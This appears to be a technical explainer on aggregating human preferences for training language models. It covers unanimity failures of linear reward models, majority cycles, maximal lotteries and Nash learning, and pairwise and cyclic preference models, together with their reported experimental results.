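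In all four datasets, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the dimension increased. The sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate dimension, both for explicit rewards and for the rewards implied by DPO.

This minimum needs another explanation, because the theorem assumes that each representation keeps all the information in the smaller ones. A score head can ignore added features, so every reward that was available before is still available, and the lowest attainable total can't rise. If the agreement cost rises, the embedding loss must fall by at least as much. The synthetic codes satisfy this assumption by design, so any rise in their total must come from fitting or estimation. Perhaps gradient descent stopped further from the best scores at higher dimensions, where it had more scores to fit.

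We can conclude little about large reward models from this evidence. A large language model gives almost any two texts different representations, so in this framework it merges no responses. If the score head could also be any function, each response could have any reward, and the fit would follow the Borda order as it does for free rewards. Real score heads are much more limited, usually to a single linear layer, and the bound doesn't measure the effect of that limit. The size of the bound also depends on how often people's preferences have large cycle sums, which researchers have not yet measured for language models' responses.

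The paper also considers training the representation and reward together while the language model shifts toward high-scoring responses. It proves that neither the embedding error nor the frequency of cycles is guaranteed to fall from round to round. In a ten-round synthetic run, the total loss rose. The process can settle only when all the responses the model still produces have equal rewards. This result depends on measuring each round's drift from the previous round's model. The usual penalty measures drift from the starting model, which lets training settle while rewards still differ.

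### How a linear reward can contradict everyone

A linear reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, which restricts the rankings it can produce. If three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, it can produce only two of the six possible rankings, and neither puts the response with value 1 first.

When each response's reward can be set independently, a response that everyone prefers to another always gets a higher reward, because its Borda score is higher. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that linear rewards can violate this condition, called unanimity. They assume that each annotator's ranking comes from some linear reward. Any one annotator's reward therefore respects every unanimous preference, but training can still produce a linear reward that does not.

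Suppose two thirds of annotators care only about accuracy and one third only about friendliness, and each annotator compares every pair among four responses.

| Response | Accuracy | Friendliness | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 10 | 94 | 0 |
| K | 11 | 100 | −0.007 |
| L | 90 | 84 | 0.58 |
| M | 100 | 4 | 0.83 |

K is more accurate and friendlier than J, so everyone prefers K. The best Bradley-Terry fit still gives J the higher reward and predicts that only 49.8 percent of annotators will choose K.

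The cause is the comparison between L and M. Two thirds of annotators prefer M to L for its slightly higher accuracy, and the same two thirds prefer L to J, where the difference in accuracy is eight times as large. The labels don't record the size of the difference, so fitting the model pushes both pairs toward a substantial reward gap. A weight on accuracy large enough to separate M from L would make the gap between L and J far too wide. A negative weight on friendliness widens the gap between M and L without this problem, because M is much less friendly than L. But it also lowers K's reward relative to J's, because K's main advantage over J is friendliness.

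Ge and colleagues prove the general result with six responses. Three are far apart, and two groups of annotators rank them in opposite orders, which determines the fitted weights. The other three are near-copies, so adding them hardly changes those weights. Both groups prefer one copy to its original, but the fitted weights give it a lower reward. The theorem covers a broad class of convex losses, including the logistic loss. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* notes an incorrect set of weights in the published proof, but the theorem still holds after the correction.

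Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare fitting a reward model to spending a budget. When annotators disagree, large reward gaps increase the loss, which limits the size of the weights. Comparisons have the most influence on how the fit distributes this limited weight when their feature differences are large or point in directions that many other comparisons share. A unanimous preference between two similar responses has little influence.

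Halpern and colleagues concede that unanimity is rare among many annotators. The failure matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in training methods that judge responses by helpfulness and harmlessness. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that a response could then receive a higher reward than another despite being both less helpful and more toxic.

### Why majority labels don't solve it

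Training on one majority label per pair fixes a related problem. Ge and colleagues prove that if the majorities form a ranking that some linear reward can produce, this training finds that ranking. In the example, two thirds of annotators rank the responses M, L, K, J, so K would correctly score above J.

But they also prove that every linear method that uses only the direction of each majority violates unanimity for some group of annotators. Sometimes no linear reward can produce the majority ranking, so the method must reverse at least one majority, and it can't tell from the directions alone which majorities are unanimous. Even Kemeny's rule can reverse a unanimous preference when it is limited to rankings that a linear reward can produce.

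Ge and colleagues' remedy, leximax Copeland, adds the unanimous preferences as constraints. It fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers only the responses that still allow some linear reward to produce the ranking and respect every unanimous preference, and it picks the one with the highest Copeland score. This guarantees unanimity and follows the majority ranking whenever a linear reward can produce it. The method needs to know which preferences are unanimous, and it assumes that each annotator's ranking is linear. If some rankings aren't linear, there may be no ranking that meets the constraints.

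### Bigger models and better-spread comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can fail even with more flexible reward models, such as polynomials of any fixed degree. Their construction needs d(d + 1) + 2 responses for degree d, which is 4 for a linear reward and 112 for degree 10. Two thirds of the annotators prefer more of one feature, the rest prefer more of another, and the fitted reward penalises both. It therefore ranks a response with slightly more of both features below one that no annotator prefers.

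The paper proves a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if the parameters are suitably limited in size. It conjectures that the result extends to transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

These theorems fix the model first and then construct responses on which it fails. If the responses are fixed first, a sufficiently flexible model can reproduce the rewards that would be best if each response's reward could be set independently, and those rewards respect unanimity. The theorems therefore don't rule out that a larger model would do better on a given dataset.

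Hollender and Kraiczy also ask whether better data could help. They show that a linear fit respects unanimity, even on pairs outside the training data, under these conditions:

- The differences between compared responses point in every direction of the feature space equally often.
- All the differences have the same length.
- Every annotator's preferences are linear, and at least two annotators' preferences point in different directions.

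Uniform directions aren't enough if the feature differences vary in length. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling each difference before computing the loss. To make the directions more uniform, Hollender and Kraiczy suggest giving more weight to comparisons in rare directions or collecting more of them, but they don't prove that reweighting a finite dataset restores unanimity.

In the accuracy example, the feature difference between J and K is about 6 points long, while the others are between 81 and 131. Rescaling them all to the same length is enough on its own to give friendliness a positive weight and put K's score above J's. However, L now scores above M, although two thirds of annotators prefer M.

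Hollender and Kraiczy prove that majorities can lose in this way even with ideal data. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* therefore wrongly credits them with a reweighting that enforces both unanimity and the majority ranking. Hollender and Kraiczy also question whether following the majority is desirable here. If 51 percent of votes favour one direction and 49 percent another, the majority standard gives the smaller group no influence. Many developers would probably prefer L, which is almost as accurate as M and far friendlier.

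### Removing majorities before fitting

Majority cycles are a further obstacle, which *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* deals with before fitting:

1. Order the responses by how many others beat them by majority, starting with the fewest.
2. If the majorities contain a cycle, delete every arrow that runs from a later response to an earlier one.
3. Give each response a linear reward plus its own correction. Choose the weights, within fixed limits, and the corrections so that every remaining arrow has a reward gap of at least η, while keeping the total size of the corrections as small as possible.

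The last step is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation that computers solve efficiently.

Deletion never removes a unanimous preference. If everyone prefers y to y′, then y′ loses to y and to every response that beats y, so y has fewer losses than y′ and comes before it. A Condorcet winner comes first because it has no losses.

The resulting rewards respect unanimity, rank any Condorcet winner first and reproduce the majority ranking if there is one. If there are no ties, they also meet the winner standard for the top cycle. Every response in the cycle has fewer losses than any response outside it, so it gets a higher reward, which matches the majority preference between the two. In the five-response example, D therefore scores below A, B and C.

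Within a cycle, the result can depend on how the developer breaks ties. When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each has one loss. If the developer lists them in the order A, B, C, the method deletes only C's win over A. If the order is A, C, B, it also deletes B's win over C. In a tournament, the method deletes at most five times as many wins as necessary.

The proof that deletion spares unanimous preferences requires each annotator to have a consistent ranking and the counts to cover the same annotators on every pair, even though the paper says it makes no assumptions about the voters or how developers collected the comparisons. With one label per pair, every preference looks unanimous, and no reward can match them all if the labels form a cycle.

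The guarantees apply only to rewards that include the corrections. A new response has no correction, so a developer who wants to score it can use only the linear part, which has no such guarantees. With large enough corrections, the method could also produce any ranking without using the features at all.

Minimising the corrections doesn't always produce the best linear part. In one of the paper's examples, with four responses and a single feature, it gives the feature a negative weight and reverses four of the six preferences, whereas a positive weight would reverse only two. A second version of the method therefore adds a penalty whenever the linear part alone falls short of the required gap.

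The paper tested both versions on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements to help groups find common ground. In each group, five people had ranked four statements. Each trial used 500 groups and 768 features from a sentence encoder. The researchers dropped the corrections before counting errors.

| Method | Remaining majority preferences reversed | Unanimous preferences reversed |
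|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 17.5% | 2.2% |
| Smallest corrections | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| With the added penalty | 1.4% | 0.4% |

The researchers counted errors on the same preferences they used to fit their method, so the table doesn't show how well the rewards would rank statements from new groups. The comparison also favours their method because it fits the majority preferences directly, while the Bradley-Terry model is fitted to match the size of each split.

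## Choosing at random among the responses in a cycle

A reward has to put one member of a cycle first or score them all equally. But a language model can give different responses to different users, so a developer could let it choose among the members at random. Social choice theory has a rule for setting the probabilities, the maximal lottery, which Germain Kreweras introduced in 1965 and Peter Fishburn later developed systematically.

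### A game on majority margins

Two players each name a response in secret, as in the game that defines the bipartisan set, but the loser pays the winner the majority margin instead of a dollar. If 60 percent of annotators prefer the first player's response, the second player pays the first 0.2.

A player can choose at random, naming each response y with probability p(y). If the opponent uses probabilities q, the first player's average payoff is

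Σ p(y) q(y′) M(y, y′),

where M(y, y′) is the majority margin of y over y′ and the sum runs over all pairs. A maximal lottery is a p for which this is never negative, whatever q the opponent uses. Halpern and colleagues note that von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one exists. For a small pool, a linear program finds it.

In the five-response example, the maximal lottery gives A, B and C a probability of one third each. If the opponent names A, the player loses 1/3 by naming B, gains 1/3 by naming C and gets nothing by naming A, which averages to zero. The average is also zero if the opponent names B or C. The player gains 0.02 on average against D and 0.1 against E. The opponent therefore can't average more than zero with any mixture of the five responses, and loses on average if the mixture includes D or E.

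The margins affect the probabilities when they differ. In the earlier population, 65 percent prefer A to B, 75 percent prefer B to C and 60 percent prefer C to A, so the margins are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. A therefore gets 50 percent, B 20 percent and C 30 percent. (With the same payment for every win, each would get a third.)

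B had the highest Bradley-Terry reward in this population, yet the lottery gives it the lowest probability. B's big win over C raises its average share. In the game, that win also gives the opponent a reason to name B, and the best reply to B is A.

The same logic means that extra support can lower a response's probability. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer A to B, 60 percent prefer B to C, and 60 percent prefer C to A, so each response has probability one third. If another 10 percent of people move A above B and change nothing else, the probabilities of A and B fall to one quarter each and C's rises to one half.

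### Why the lottery stays inside the top cycle

Shi and colleagues prove that a maximal lottery never gives probability to a response outside the top cycle. Suppose a lottery does. If it gives no probability to members of the top cycle, an opponent can name any member and win every time. Otherwise, the opponent can copy the lottery's probabilities for the members, scaled up to total 100 percent. The player using the lottery then averages a payoff of zero when naming a member, because both sides choose members in the same proportions and the margins cancel. But the player loses whenever the lottery picks an outsider, because every member beats every outsider. The player's overall average payoff is therefore negative, so the lottery isn't maximal.

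The lottery can also leave out members of the top cycle. In the earlier four-response example, it chooses a, b and d with probability one third each and never chooses c, which everyone ranks below b. The lottery is also less sensitive to narrow majorities than the top cycle is. If four annotators reversed A's win over D in the five-response example, D would join the top cycle, but the lottery would still never choose it, because D loses more against B and C than it gains against A.

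### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues applied this idea to language models in 2024 and called it Nash learning from human feedback. Two language models play the game, and each names a response by writing it. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. For one prompt and a fixed list of responses, with no penalty for departing from a reference model, the equilibrium strategies are exactly the maximal lotteries.

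Training works as follows:

1. Train a pairwise preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the share of people who prefer the first.
2. Have the language model write a response y, and have an opponent model write a response y′.
3. Use the predicted share P(y, y′) as the reward for y. Make y more likely if the share is above one half, and less likely if it is below, after adjusting for the penalty described next.
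4. Update the opponent and repeat.

As in standard RLHF, a penalty keeps the model near its starting point. The payoff to a model π against an opponent π′ becomes

P(π, π′) − β × KL(π, π_ref) + β × KL(π′, π_ref),

where P(π, π′) is the average preference share of π's responses against those of π′. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium.

At that equilibrium, the probability of each response y is its starting probability times exp(s(y)/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. This is the RLHF formula with the reward replaced by s(y), y's average share against the trained model's own responses rather than against a pool the developer collected. As Nash learning makes E rare, D loses the advantage it gets in a Bradley-Terry fit from beating E.

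The penalty has to be very weak before D disappears, however. This is the equilibrium for the five-response example when the starting model gives all five responses equally often:

| Penalty strength β | A, B and C (each) | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23% | 26% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 30% | 11% | under 0.01% |
| 0.001 | 33% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

At β = 0.1, D is still the most likely response. The guarantee about the top cycle applies only as the penalty approaches zero.

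Finding the equilibrium is harder than maximising a reward. If each update trained the model to beat its latest version, the model could go around the cycle forever, from A to C to B and back to A. In some older algorithms, only the average of all past strategies converges, and storing many past versions of a large language model takes a lot of storage space. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, instead uses an opponent partway between the current model and the starting model. They prove that the latest model approaches the equilibrium, with a KL divergence of at most 8/(β²(T + 1)) after T updates. The proof treats each response's probability as a separate number, so it doesn't cover neural networks. Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.001 also means that the same guarantee takes 10,000 times as many updates.

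### When the solution is a single response

Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties or a penalty, the equilibrium is a single response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. A Condorcet winner beats any mixture that includes another response, so the equilibrium must give it all the probability. Conversely, a single response can be an equilibrium only if no other response beats it, and without ties this means it beats all the others and is the Condorcet winner.

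When there is no Condorcet winner, the model chooses at random among at least three responses. If it chose between only two, an opponent who always named the one the majority prefers would tie when the model gave that response and win when it gave the other.

Liu and colleagues present the lottery as a way to preserve minority preferences, since by their earlier theorem Condorcet winners are rare when a fixed panel ranks many responses. But the lottery protects minorities only when there is no Condorcet winner. If 51 percent of people prefer one response to every other, it gets all the probability, whatever the other 49 percent prefer. The lottery would have given one option all the probability in nearly every election that Barbaro and Kurella studied. If people's preferences between responses resemble those in the elections, Nash learning will usually settle on one response too.

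### Changing the payoff

The payoff doesn't have to be the preference share itself. Shi and colleagues consider games that pay f(t) when the first player's response has a preference share of t, for any function f. Assuming no ties, they work out which functions give the model certain properties:

| Property | Condition on f |
|---|---|
| The model always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one | f(t) ≥ f(½) when t > ½, and f(t) < f(½) when t < ½ |
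| It also gives more than one response if there isn't | f(t) + f(1 − t) ≥ 2f(½), and f(t) < f(½) when t < ½ |
| It gives only responses from the top cycle (Smith consistency) | f(t) + f(1 − t) = 2f(½), and f(t) < f(½) when t < ½ |

The last two rows assume that f is continuous at one half. Log-odds meet all three conditions, as the shares do. In the cycle with unequal margins, log-odds give A, B and C probabilities of 52, 19 and 29 percent, similar to those the shares give.

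The conditions also show which errors in a preference model matter. An imperfect model has the same effect as a different f. If it gets every majority right, it still finds the Condorcet winner. Smith consistency also requires its predictions for the two orders of a pair to sum to one, and Shi and colleagues note that several preference models in use don't guarantee this.

A small bias toward the response shown first can have a large effect on the trained model's best strategy. Suppose the preference model adds 5 percentage points to whichever response comes first, except when the two responses are identical, and the trained model's response always comes first. In the five-response example, the trained model's best strategy is then to give D 40 percent of the time and A, B and C 20 percent each. Averaging the predictions over both orders removes this bias.

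### Matching a target distribution

Some developers might want a model to reflect the spread of opinion even when one response is the clear winner. If the Bradley-Terry model is true, a natural target gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r(y)). Two responses that split people 51 to 49 would then appear 51 and 49 percent of the time.

Shi and colleagues prove that no game with a practical payoff can do this for every target. A practical payoff here is the same constant whenever both players name the same response. When the responses differ, it is a smooth function of the ratio of their target probabilities, and that function is the same for every target and any number of responses. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that ratio is the odds of preferring one response to the other, so the theorem covers every smooth function of the preference share.

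For the target to be the only solution, it must earn the same average payoff against every response the opponent could choose. The proof shifts a little probability from one response to another and requires that this remain true. No allowed function meets this requirement for all targets.

There is an exception if the payoff can depend on the number of responses, n. Let π* be the target, and let the payoff for naming i against j be −π*(j)/π*(i) when i ≠ j and n − 1 when i = j. Against j, each of the other n − 1 responses contributes −π*(j) to the average payoff, and j contributes (n − 1)π*(j). The average is therefore zero for every j, as required. But nobody knows n for a language model, which can write an enormous number of responses. Shi and colleagues point out that a slightly modified form of RLHF can match the target under the Bradley-Terry model, so scalar rewards do better on this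 criterion.

### How much average utility each method can lose

Someone who cares about average utility will want to know how far a model's responses fall short of the best average, given that labels don't reveal utilities.

The two sets of utilities given earlier for Condorcet's profile show why a lottery might help. Both produce the same labels, but A has the highest average utility in the first and B in the second. A model that always gives A gets an average utility of 4 in the first but only 1.7 in the second, while the lottery gets 2.3 in both.

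Halpern and colleagues report general bounds by Gölz and colleagues, who assume that every annotator's utilities lie between 0 and 1. Each annotator chooses according to a Bradley-Terry model of their own utilities, so they pick the better of two responses with probability σ(ηg), where g is the utility gap and η, which is the same for everyone, measures how reliably people choose. Distortion is the best possible average utility divided by the average the method achieves, in the worst population consistent with the preference shares.

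| Method, with no penalty | Worst-case distortion for large η |
|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | At most about η/2 |
| Always giving the response with the highest reward | At least about η, and at most proportional to η² |
| Any method, with one comparison per annotator | At least about η/2 |

So no method can achieve a better worst case from such data than the lottery, and the lottery's worst case is at least twice as good as reward maximisation's. The lottery's bound also holds with a KL penalty, if we compare the model only with others that stay equally close to the starting model.

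The guarantee is still weak. With η = 20, someone whose utilities for two responses differ by 0.1 chooses the better one 88 percent of the time, yet under the bound the lottery's average utility could be as low as about a tenth of the best average. For perfectly consistent annotators, like those in Condorcet's profile, η is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. We also can't infer from worst cases which method does better in a typical population.

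### Different answers to the same question

A maximal lottery can give two users different answers to the same question. Pásztor and colleagues consider this undesirable where people need consistency. A user who gets A might also complain that two thirds of annotators prefer C to A.

The second complaint applies to any choice from this cycle, since every member loses to another. When the members are symmetric, as in Condorcet's profile, always giving A would favour one group for no reason. A developer who needs consistency could draw once for each prompt and keep the result, which still gives every member an equal chance. Choosing at random is harder to defend when the question has a correct answer and the cycle comes from labelling mistakes, because the draw may mix right and wrong answers.

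Pásztor and colleagues propose a different game, Stackelberg learning, in which the players move in turn. A Leader writes a response, then a Follower sees it and tries to write one that people prefer. Without a penalty, the Leader has no reason to randomise, so it follows the maximin rule and chooses the response whose worst preference share is highest. In the cycle with unequal margins, the Leader chooses A, whose worst share is 40 percent, and the Follower replies with C.

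In the five-response example, however, the maximin rule chooses D, so the game gives up Smith consistency in exchange for a definite first answer.

Pásztor and colleagues argue for the second player mainly on the grounds that users often ask for another try. Suppose a user's favourite is A and the population has Condorcet's three equal groups. Two independent draws from the lottery include A 56 percent of the time, and three draws include it 70 percent of the time. If the Leader starts at random and the Follower keeps improving on the last response, two responses include A 67 percent of the time, and three always do. A lottery without repeats would do just as well here, although repeats are harder to avoid when a model can phrase the same answer in many ways.

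### Probabilities and the sizes of groups

The probability that the maximal lottery gives a response can differ from the share of people who like that response best. In the cycle with unequal margins, B is the favourite of 35 percent of people but gets 20 percent of the probability, while C is the favourite of 25 percent and gets 30 percent. In the five-response example, D is the favourite of 49 percent and gets none. If the share of people who prefer D to each of A, B and C rose from 49 to 51 percent, D's probability would jump from 0 to 100 percent.

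Kim and colleagues call the alternative population-proportional alignment. It requires the probability of choosing each response to be at least some positive fraction of the share of people who rank it first. This conflicts with always choosing the Condorcet winner, which gives every other response zero probability even if some people rank it first.

No method can guarantee exact proportionality from pairwise data, because populations with different favourites can have the same preference shares. But the shares do limit how many people can have each response as their favourite. If only 40 percent of people prefer A to C, at most 40 percent can have A as their favourite. Kim and colleagues use each response's lowest preference share as its upper limit and set the probabilities in proportion to these limits.

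| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal cycle: people who rank it first | 40% | 35% | 25% | – | – |
| Maximal lottery | 50% | 20% | 30% | – | – |
| Proportional method | 40% | 35% | 25% | – | – |
| Five-response example: people who rank it first | 17% | 17% | 17% | 49% | 0% |
| Maximal lottery | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Proportional method | 22% | 22% | 22% | 32% | 3% |

The method recovers the group sizes exactly in the first population and does much better than the lottery in the second. But it gives E 3 percent of the time, though nobody ranks E first and 95 percent of people prefer D to E.

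An adjustable version shifts probability toward the response with the highest limit. At its most extreme setting, it too becomes the maximin rule, which always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one but isn't Smith consistent.

Kim and colleagues tested the trade-off on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The films chosen by Nash learning beat a random film 77 percent of the time, and those chosen by RLHF did so 78 percent of the time, but both methods gave some groups' favourites no probability. The proportional method gave every group's favourite at least 49 percent of its proportional share, but had a win rate of 60 percent.

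### Copies and near-copies

Exact copies don't distort a maximal lottery. If Condorcet's profile contains ten identical versions of A, they split A's one-third probability, whereas the Bradley-Terry fit gives C a much higher reward. Copies also affect the proportional method. One extra copy of A in the five-response example raises A's combined probability from 22 to 36 percent.

Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can still change the lottery, however close they are. Suppose someone adds a version of A with one word changed, and 50.1 percent of people prefer the new version. If the two do equally well against B and C, the new version gets all the probability A had.

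This may hardly matter to users, since they still get some version of A one third of the time. When the original lottery is the only optimal one, sufficiently close copies can't move much probability from one kind of answer to another. If ties make several lotteries optimal, a tiny difference can determine which one is chosen.

### Training experiments

In an experiment now mainly of historical interest, Munos and colleagues (2024) trained models to summarise text and used another language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. The best version of Nash-MD beat the RLHF model in 59.8 percent of comparisons and came out ahead of all 12 other models. Its opponent in training was mostly the current model, mixed with a little of the starting model. A model trained against the starting model alone won only 14.8 percent of its comparisons with the RLHF model. Munos and colleagues said that the results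 didn't establish an advantage over RLHF, because the two methods relied on different learned models of preference.

Their results contain a small cycle. RLHF beat a model trained purely against itself by 51.1 to 48.9 percent. That model beat one version of Nash-MD by 50.1 to 49.9, and that version beat RLHF by the same margin. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

In 2025, Pásztor and colleagues compared the methods on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, using a preference model trained on human labels from the HelpSteer2 dataset.

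| Trained model | Against the starting model | Against RLHF | Against Nash-MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 59.3% | – | 39.3% |
| Nash-MD | 72.1% | 60.7% | – |
| Stackelberg Leader | 73.4% | 61.3% | 50.3% |
| Stackelberg Follower | 80.0% | 65.6% | 59.4% |

The Follower has the advantage of seeing a first attempt before it writes. The judge was a preference model, so the results don't show what people would choose. Win rates also don't measure whether a model mixes responses in the right proportions when there is a cycle.

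Pásztor and colleagues also trained a model with 8 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that approximates human comparisons, its length-adjusted win rate rose from 8.8 percent to 35.0 percent for the Leader and 44.6 percent for the Follower. A DPO model with the same starting point scored 33.4 percent. On a test of following precise instructions, the DPO model did best, scoring 75.2 percent to the Leader's 71.7 and the Follower's 61.9.

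## Models that can store cyclic preferences

Nash learning and similar methods need a preference model that can predict cyclic preferences, which a single scalar reward can't do. Some researchers build models that score pairs of responses, and others use several scalar rewards.

### Comparing two responses at once

A pairwise preference model takes the prompt and both responses together as input. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* describes two versions. PairRM joins the three texts and adds a classifier that outputs a preference. The other version, from research on Nash learning, uses a language model instructed to act as an expert rater and answer 1 or 2, and takes the score from its next-word prediction.

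The model makes a separate prediction for each pair, so its predictions need not fit a ranking. It can predict that 67 percent prefer A to B, 67 percent prefer B to C and 67 percent prefer C to A.

Pairwise models can store cyclic preferences, but they need more computation than scalar reward models. A scalar reward model scores 100 responses in 100 runs, while a pairwise model needs 4,950 runs to compare every pair, and each run processes two responses. The difference matters when a developer generates many responses to pick the best, or compares whole groups of responses at every training step.

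The predictions can also depend on the order of the responses. Many language models process text from left to right, so the first response can affect how they process the second, but not the other way round. According to *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, shuffling the order during training reduces the problem but leaves the predictions highly asymmetric, though the paper gives no measurements. Averaging over both orders removes the asymmetry but doubles the number of runs, to 9,900 for 100 responses.

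### Turning responses into vectors

The General Preference Model (GPM), introduced in the same paper, avoids both costs. It runs once per response and outputs a vector. In the simplest version, each vector has two numbers. If y has the vector (a, b) and y′ has (a′, b′), the score of y over y′ is

s(y, y′) = λ(ab′ − ba′),

and the predicted share is σ(s(y, y′)). The model calculates the positive number λ from the prompt. Swapping the responses only changes the sign of the score, so the predictions for the two orders always sum to 1. Comparing all pairs still takes 4,950 calculations for 100 responses, but each is simple arithmetic on vectors that the model has already produced.

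The vectors have length 1, so each response is a point on a circle, and ab′ − ba′ is the sine of the angle from y counterclockwise to y′. Response y therefore beats every response less than half a turn counterclockwise from it. Placing A, B and C 120 degrees apart gives A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.866) and C = (−0.5, −0.866). With λ = 1, the scores are

- A over B: 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866
- B over C: (−0.5) × (−0.866) − 0.866 × (−0.5) = 0.866
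- C over A: (−0.5) × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866

The model predicts a 70 percent majority at each step of the cycle. With λ = 0.80, each score is ln 2, which gives the two-thirds majorities in Condorcet's profile.

A sine is never greater than 1, so no predicted share can exceed 73 percent when λ is 1. Predicting a larger majority requires a larger λ. The researchers also divide the scores by 0.1 during training, which has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten.

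If the vectors can have any length, the Bradley-Terry model is a special case. Giving each response the vector (r(y), 1) gives a score of r(y) − r(y′) when λ is 1. The points then lie on a straight line instead of a circle, so the preferences can't form a cycle.

### What more dimensions add

With vectors of any length, two dimensions are enough to reproduce any shares among three responses, provided none is 0 or 100 percent. But a two-dimensional model can't represent a response that beats every member of a cycle, because the responses it beats all lie within the same half turn, and responses within the same half turn can't form a cycle. For the same reason, it can't represent a response that loses to every member of a cycle. It therefore can't get all the majorities right in the five-response example, where A, B and C form a cycle and each beat D.

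GPM can therefore use longer vectors. Each pair of numbers gives a position in a separate plane, and the model adds the scores from all the planes. Two planes can reproduce all ten shares in the five-response example exactly. In general, n responses need at most n/2 planes.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proves that GPM can represent any set of log-odds if its vectors have enough dimensions. One of the paper's proofs works like a lookup table, in which each response's vector contains half its log-odds against every response. A real model has a fixed number of planes, one to four in the paper's experiments, which is too few to cover all the responses a language model can write. GPM can therefore store some cyclic patterns but not every possible one.

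### Adding a scalar reward

The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic (HRC) model, from *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, combines a scalar reward with a GPM score:

s(y, y′) = r(y) − r(y′) + c(y, y′).

Here c is the GPM score. Because c is bounded, a large enough reward can put one response above a cycle even when the model has only one plane. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 0 and form Condorcet's cycle through c, while a fourth response, W, has a reward of 2. If W has the same vector as A, the model predicts that W wins 88 percent of the time against A, 94 percent against B and 79 percent against C. W beats all three, but c still affects its margins because a vector of length 1 always lies somewhere on the circle.

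The paper justifies the separate reward with a theorem that GPM, with any fixed number of planes, can't place a dominant response above every possible cycle. The published proof considers only an arrangement that repeats the same circle in every plane, but that cycle would also fit in one plane, leaving another free for the dominant response. The theorem does hold if the model must reproduce the shares exactly. For example, suppose five responses are arranged in a circle and each beats the next two by the same majority. Reproducing their shares takes two planes, so a model with only two planes can't also include a sixth response that beats all five.

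Like HodgeRank, the HRC model is meant to separate a ranking from the cyclic part of preferences. This works only if the vectors average to zero over all responses. In one trained model, their average was about (0.13, −0.51), whose length is more than half the maximum possible. According to the paper, the supposedly cyclic part may therefore contain some of the ranking. So a large cyclic part in a trained model isn't evidence that people's preferences are cyclic.

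### Tests on artificial cycles

Both papers built cyclic data from UltraFeedback by switching the criterion from one pair to the next. UltraFeedback's ratings come from an AI model. On four such datasets, GPM predicted 100 percent of the preferences correctly, while Bradley-Terry models scored between 50.0 and 62.9 percent.

A scalar reward can get only two of the three pairs in a cycle right, so its highest possible score is about 67 percent. Three of the four Bradley-Terry models in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* came within about five points of that limit, though the paper compares their results to random guessing. The researchers trained each model for 50 passes over a few hundred examples and tested it on other comparisons from the same dataset. The experiment shows that GPM can learn a cycle when the data contain one, but it does not show that ordinary preference data contain cycles.

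*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* added a fourth response that had better ratings than the other three on every criterion used. Each prompt then had six pairs, three of which involved the dominant response. The models learned those three pairs first, which raised their accuracy from 50 to about 75 percent, and then began to learn the cycle. GPM with one plane failed to learn the cycle, as expected from the geometry. HRC with one plane learned it, and did so faster and with higher final accuracy than GPM with two planes.

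### Tests on ordinary preference data

Both papers also report a more realistic test, using models trained on about 80,000 preference pairs from the Skywork-Reward collection that were not chosen for containing cycles. Neither paper establishes how many of these labels came from people, so the results don't show how the models perform on purely human labels. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a model picks the better of two responses, and on its successor, RewardBench 2.

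| Base model | Benchmark | Bradley-Terry | GPM, one plane | GPM, two planes | HRC, one plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | RewardBench, original GPM test | 74.9% | 80.3% | 80.4% | – |
| | RewardBench, repeated for HRC | 79.8% | 81.0% | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| | RewardBench 2 | 55.9% | 55.3% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench, original GPM test | 90.6% | 91.4% | 91.6% | – |
| | RewardBench, repeated for HRC | 90.5% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.8% |
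| | RewardBench 2 | 70.1% | 70.1% | 69.7% | 71.0% |

In the original test on the smaller model, GPM with one plane led Bradley-Terry by 5.5 points. When the HRC researchers repeated the comparison, the lead was 1.2 points, mainly because their Bradley-Terry model scored higher than the original one. On RewardBench 2, GPM had no consistent advantage.

The benchmarks contain no cycles, so the remaining gains can't come from predicting them. Models only have to rank good responses above worse ones, so an ideal scalar reward could score 100 percent. Cyclic labels in the training data could still have contributed to the gains indirectly, by distorting the scalar reward, but neither paper shows that the training data contain cycles.

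Extra capacity is a simpler explanation, since GPM and HRC output more numbers per response. Minor design choices also matter about as much as the choice of model. With Llama and two planes, HRC scored 70.7 percent on RewardBench 2. Removing the rule that vectors have length 1 raised the score to 71.3 percent, an increase as large as the full model's lead over Bradley-Terry.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* also emphasises HRC's results on the Ties section of RewardBench 2, where several answers are equally correct. With Llama, HRC scored 74.51 percent and Bradley-Terry 73.53 percent. All the reported Ties scores are multiples of 1/102, so this lead probably amounts to one prompt.

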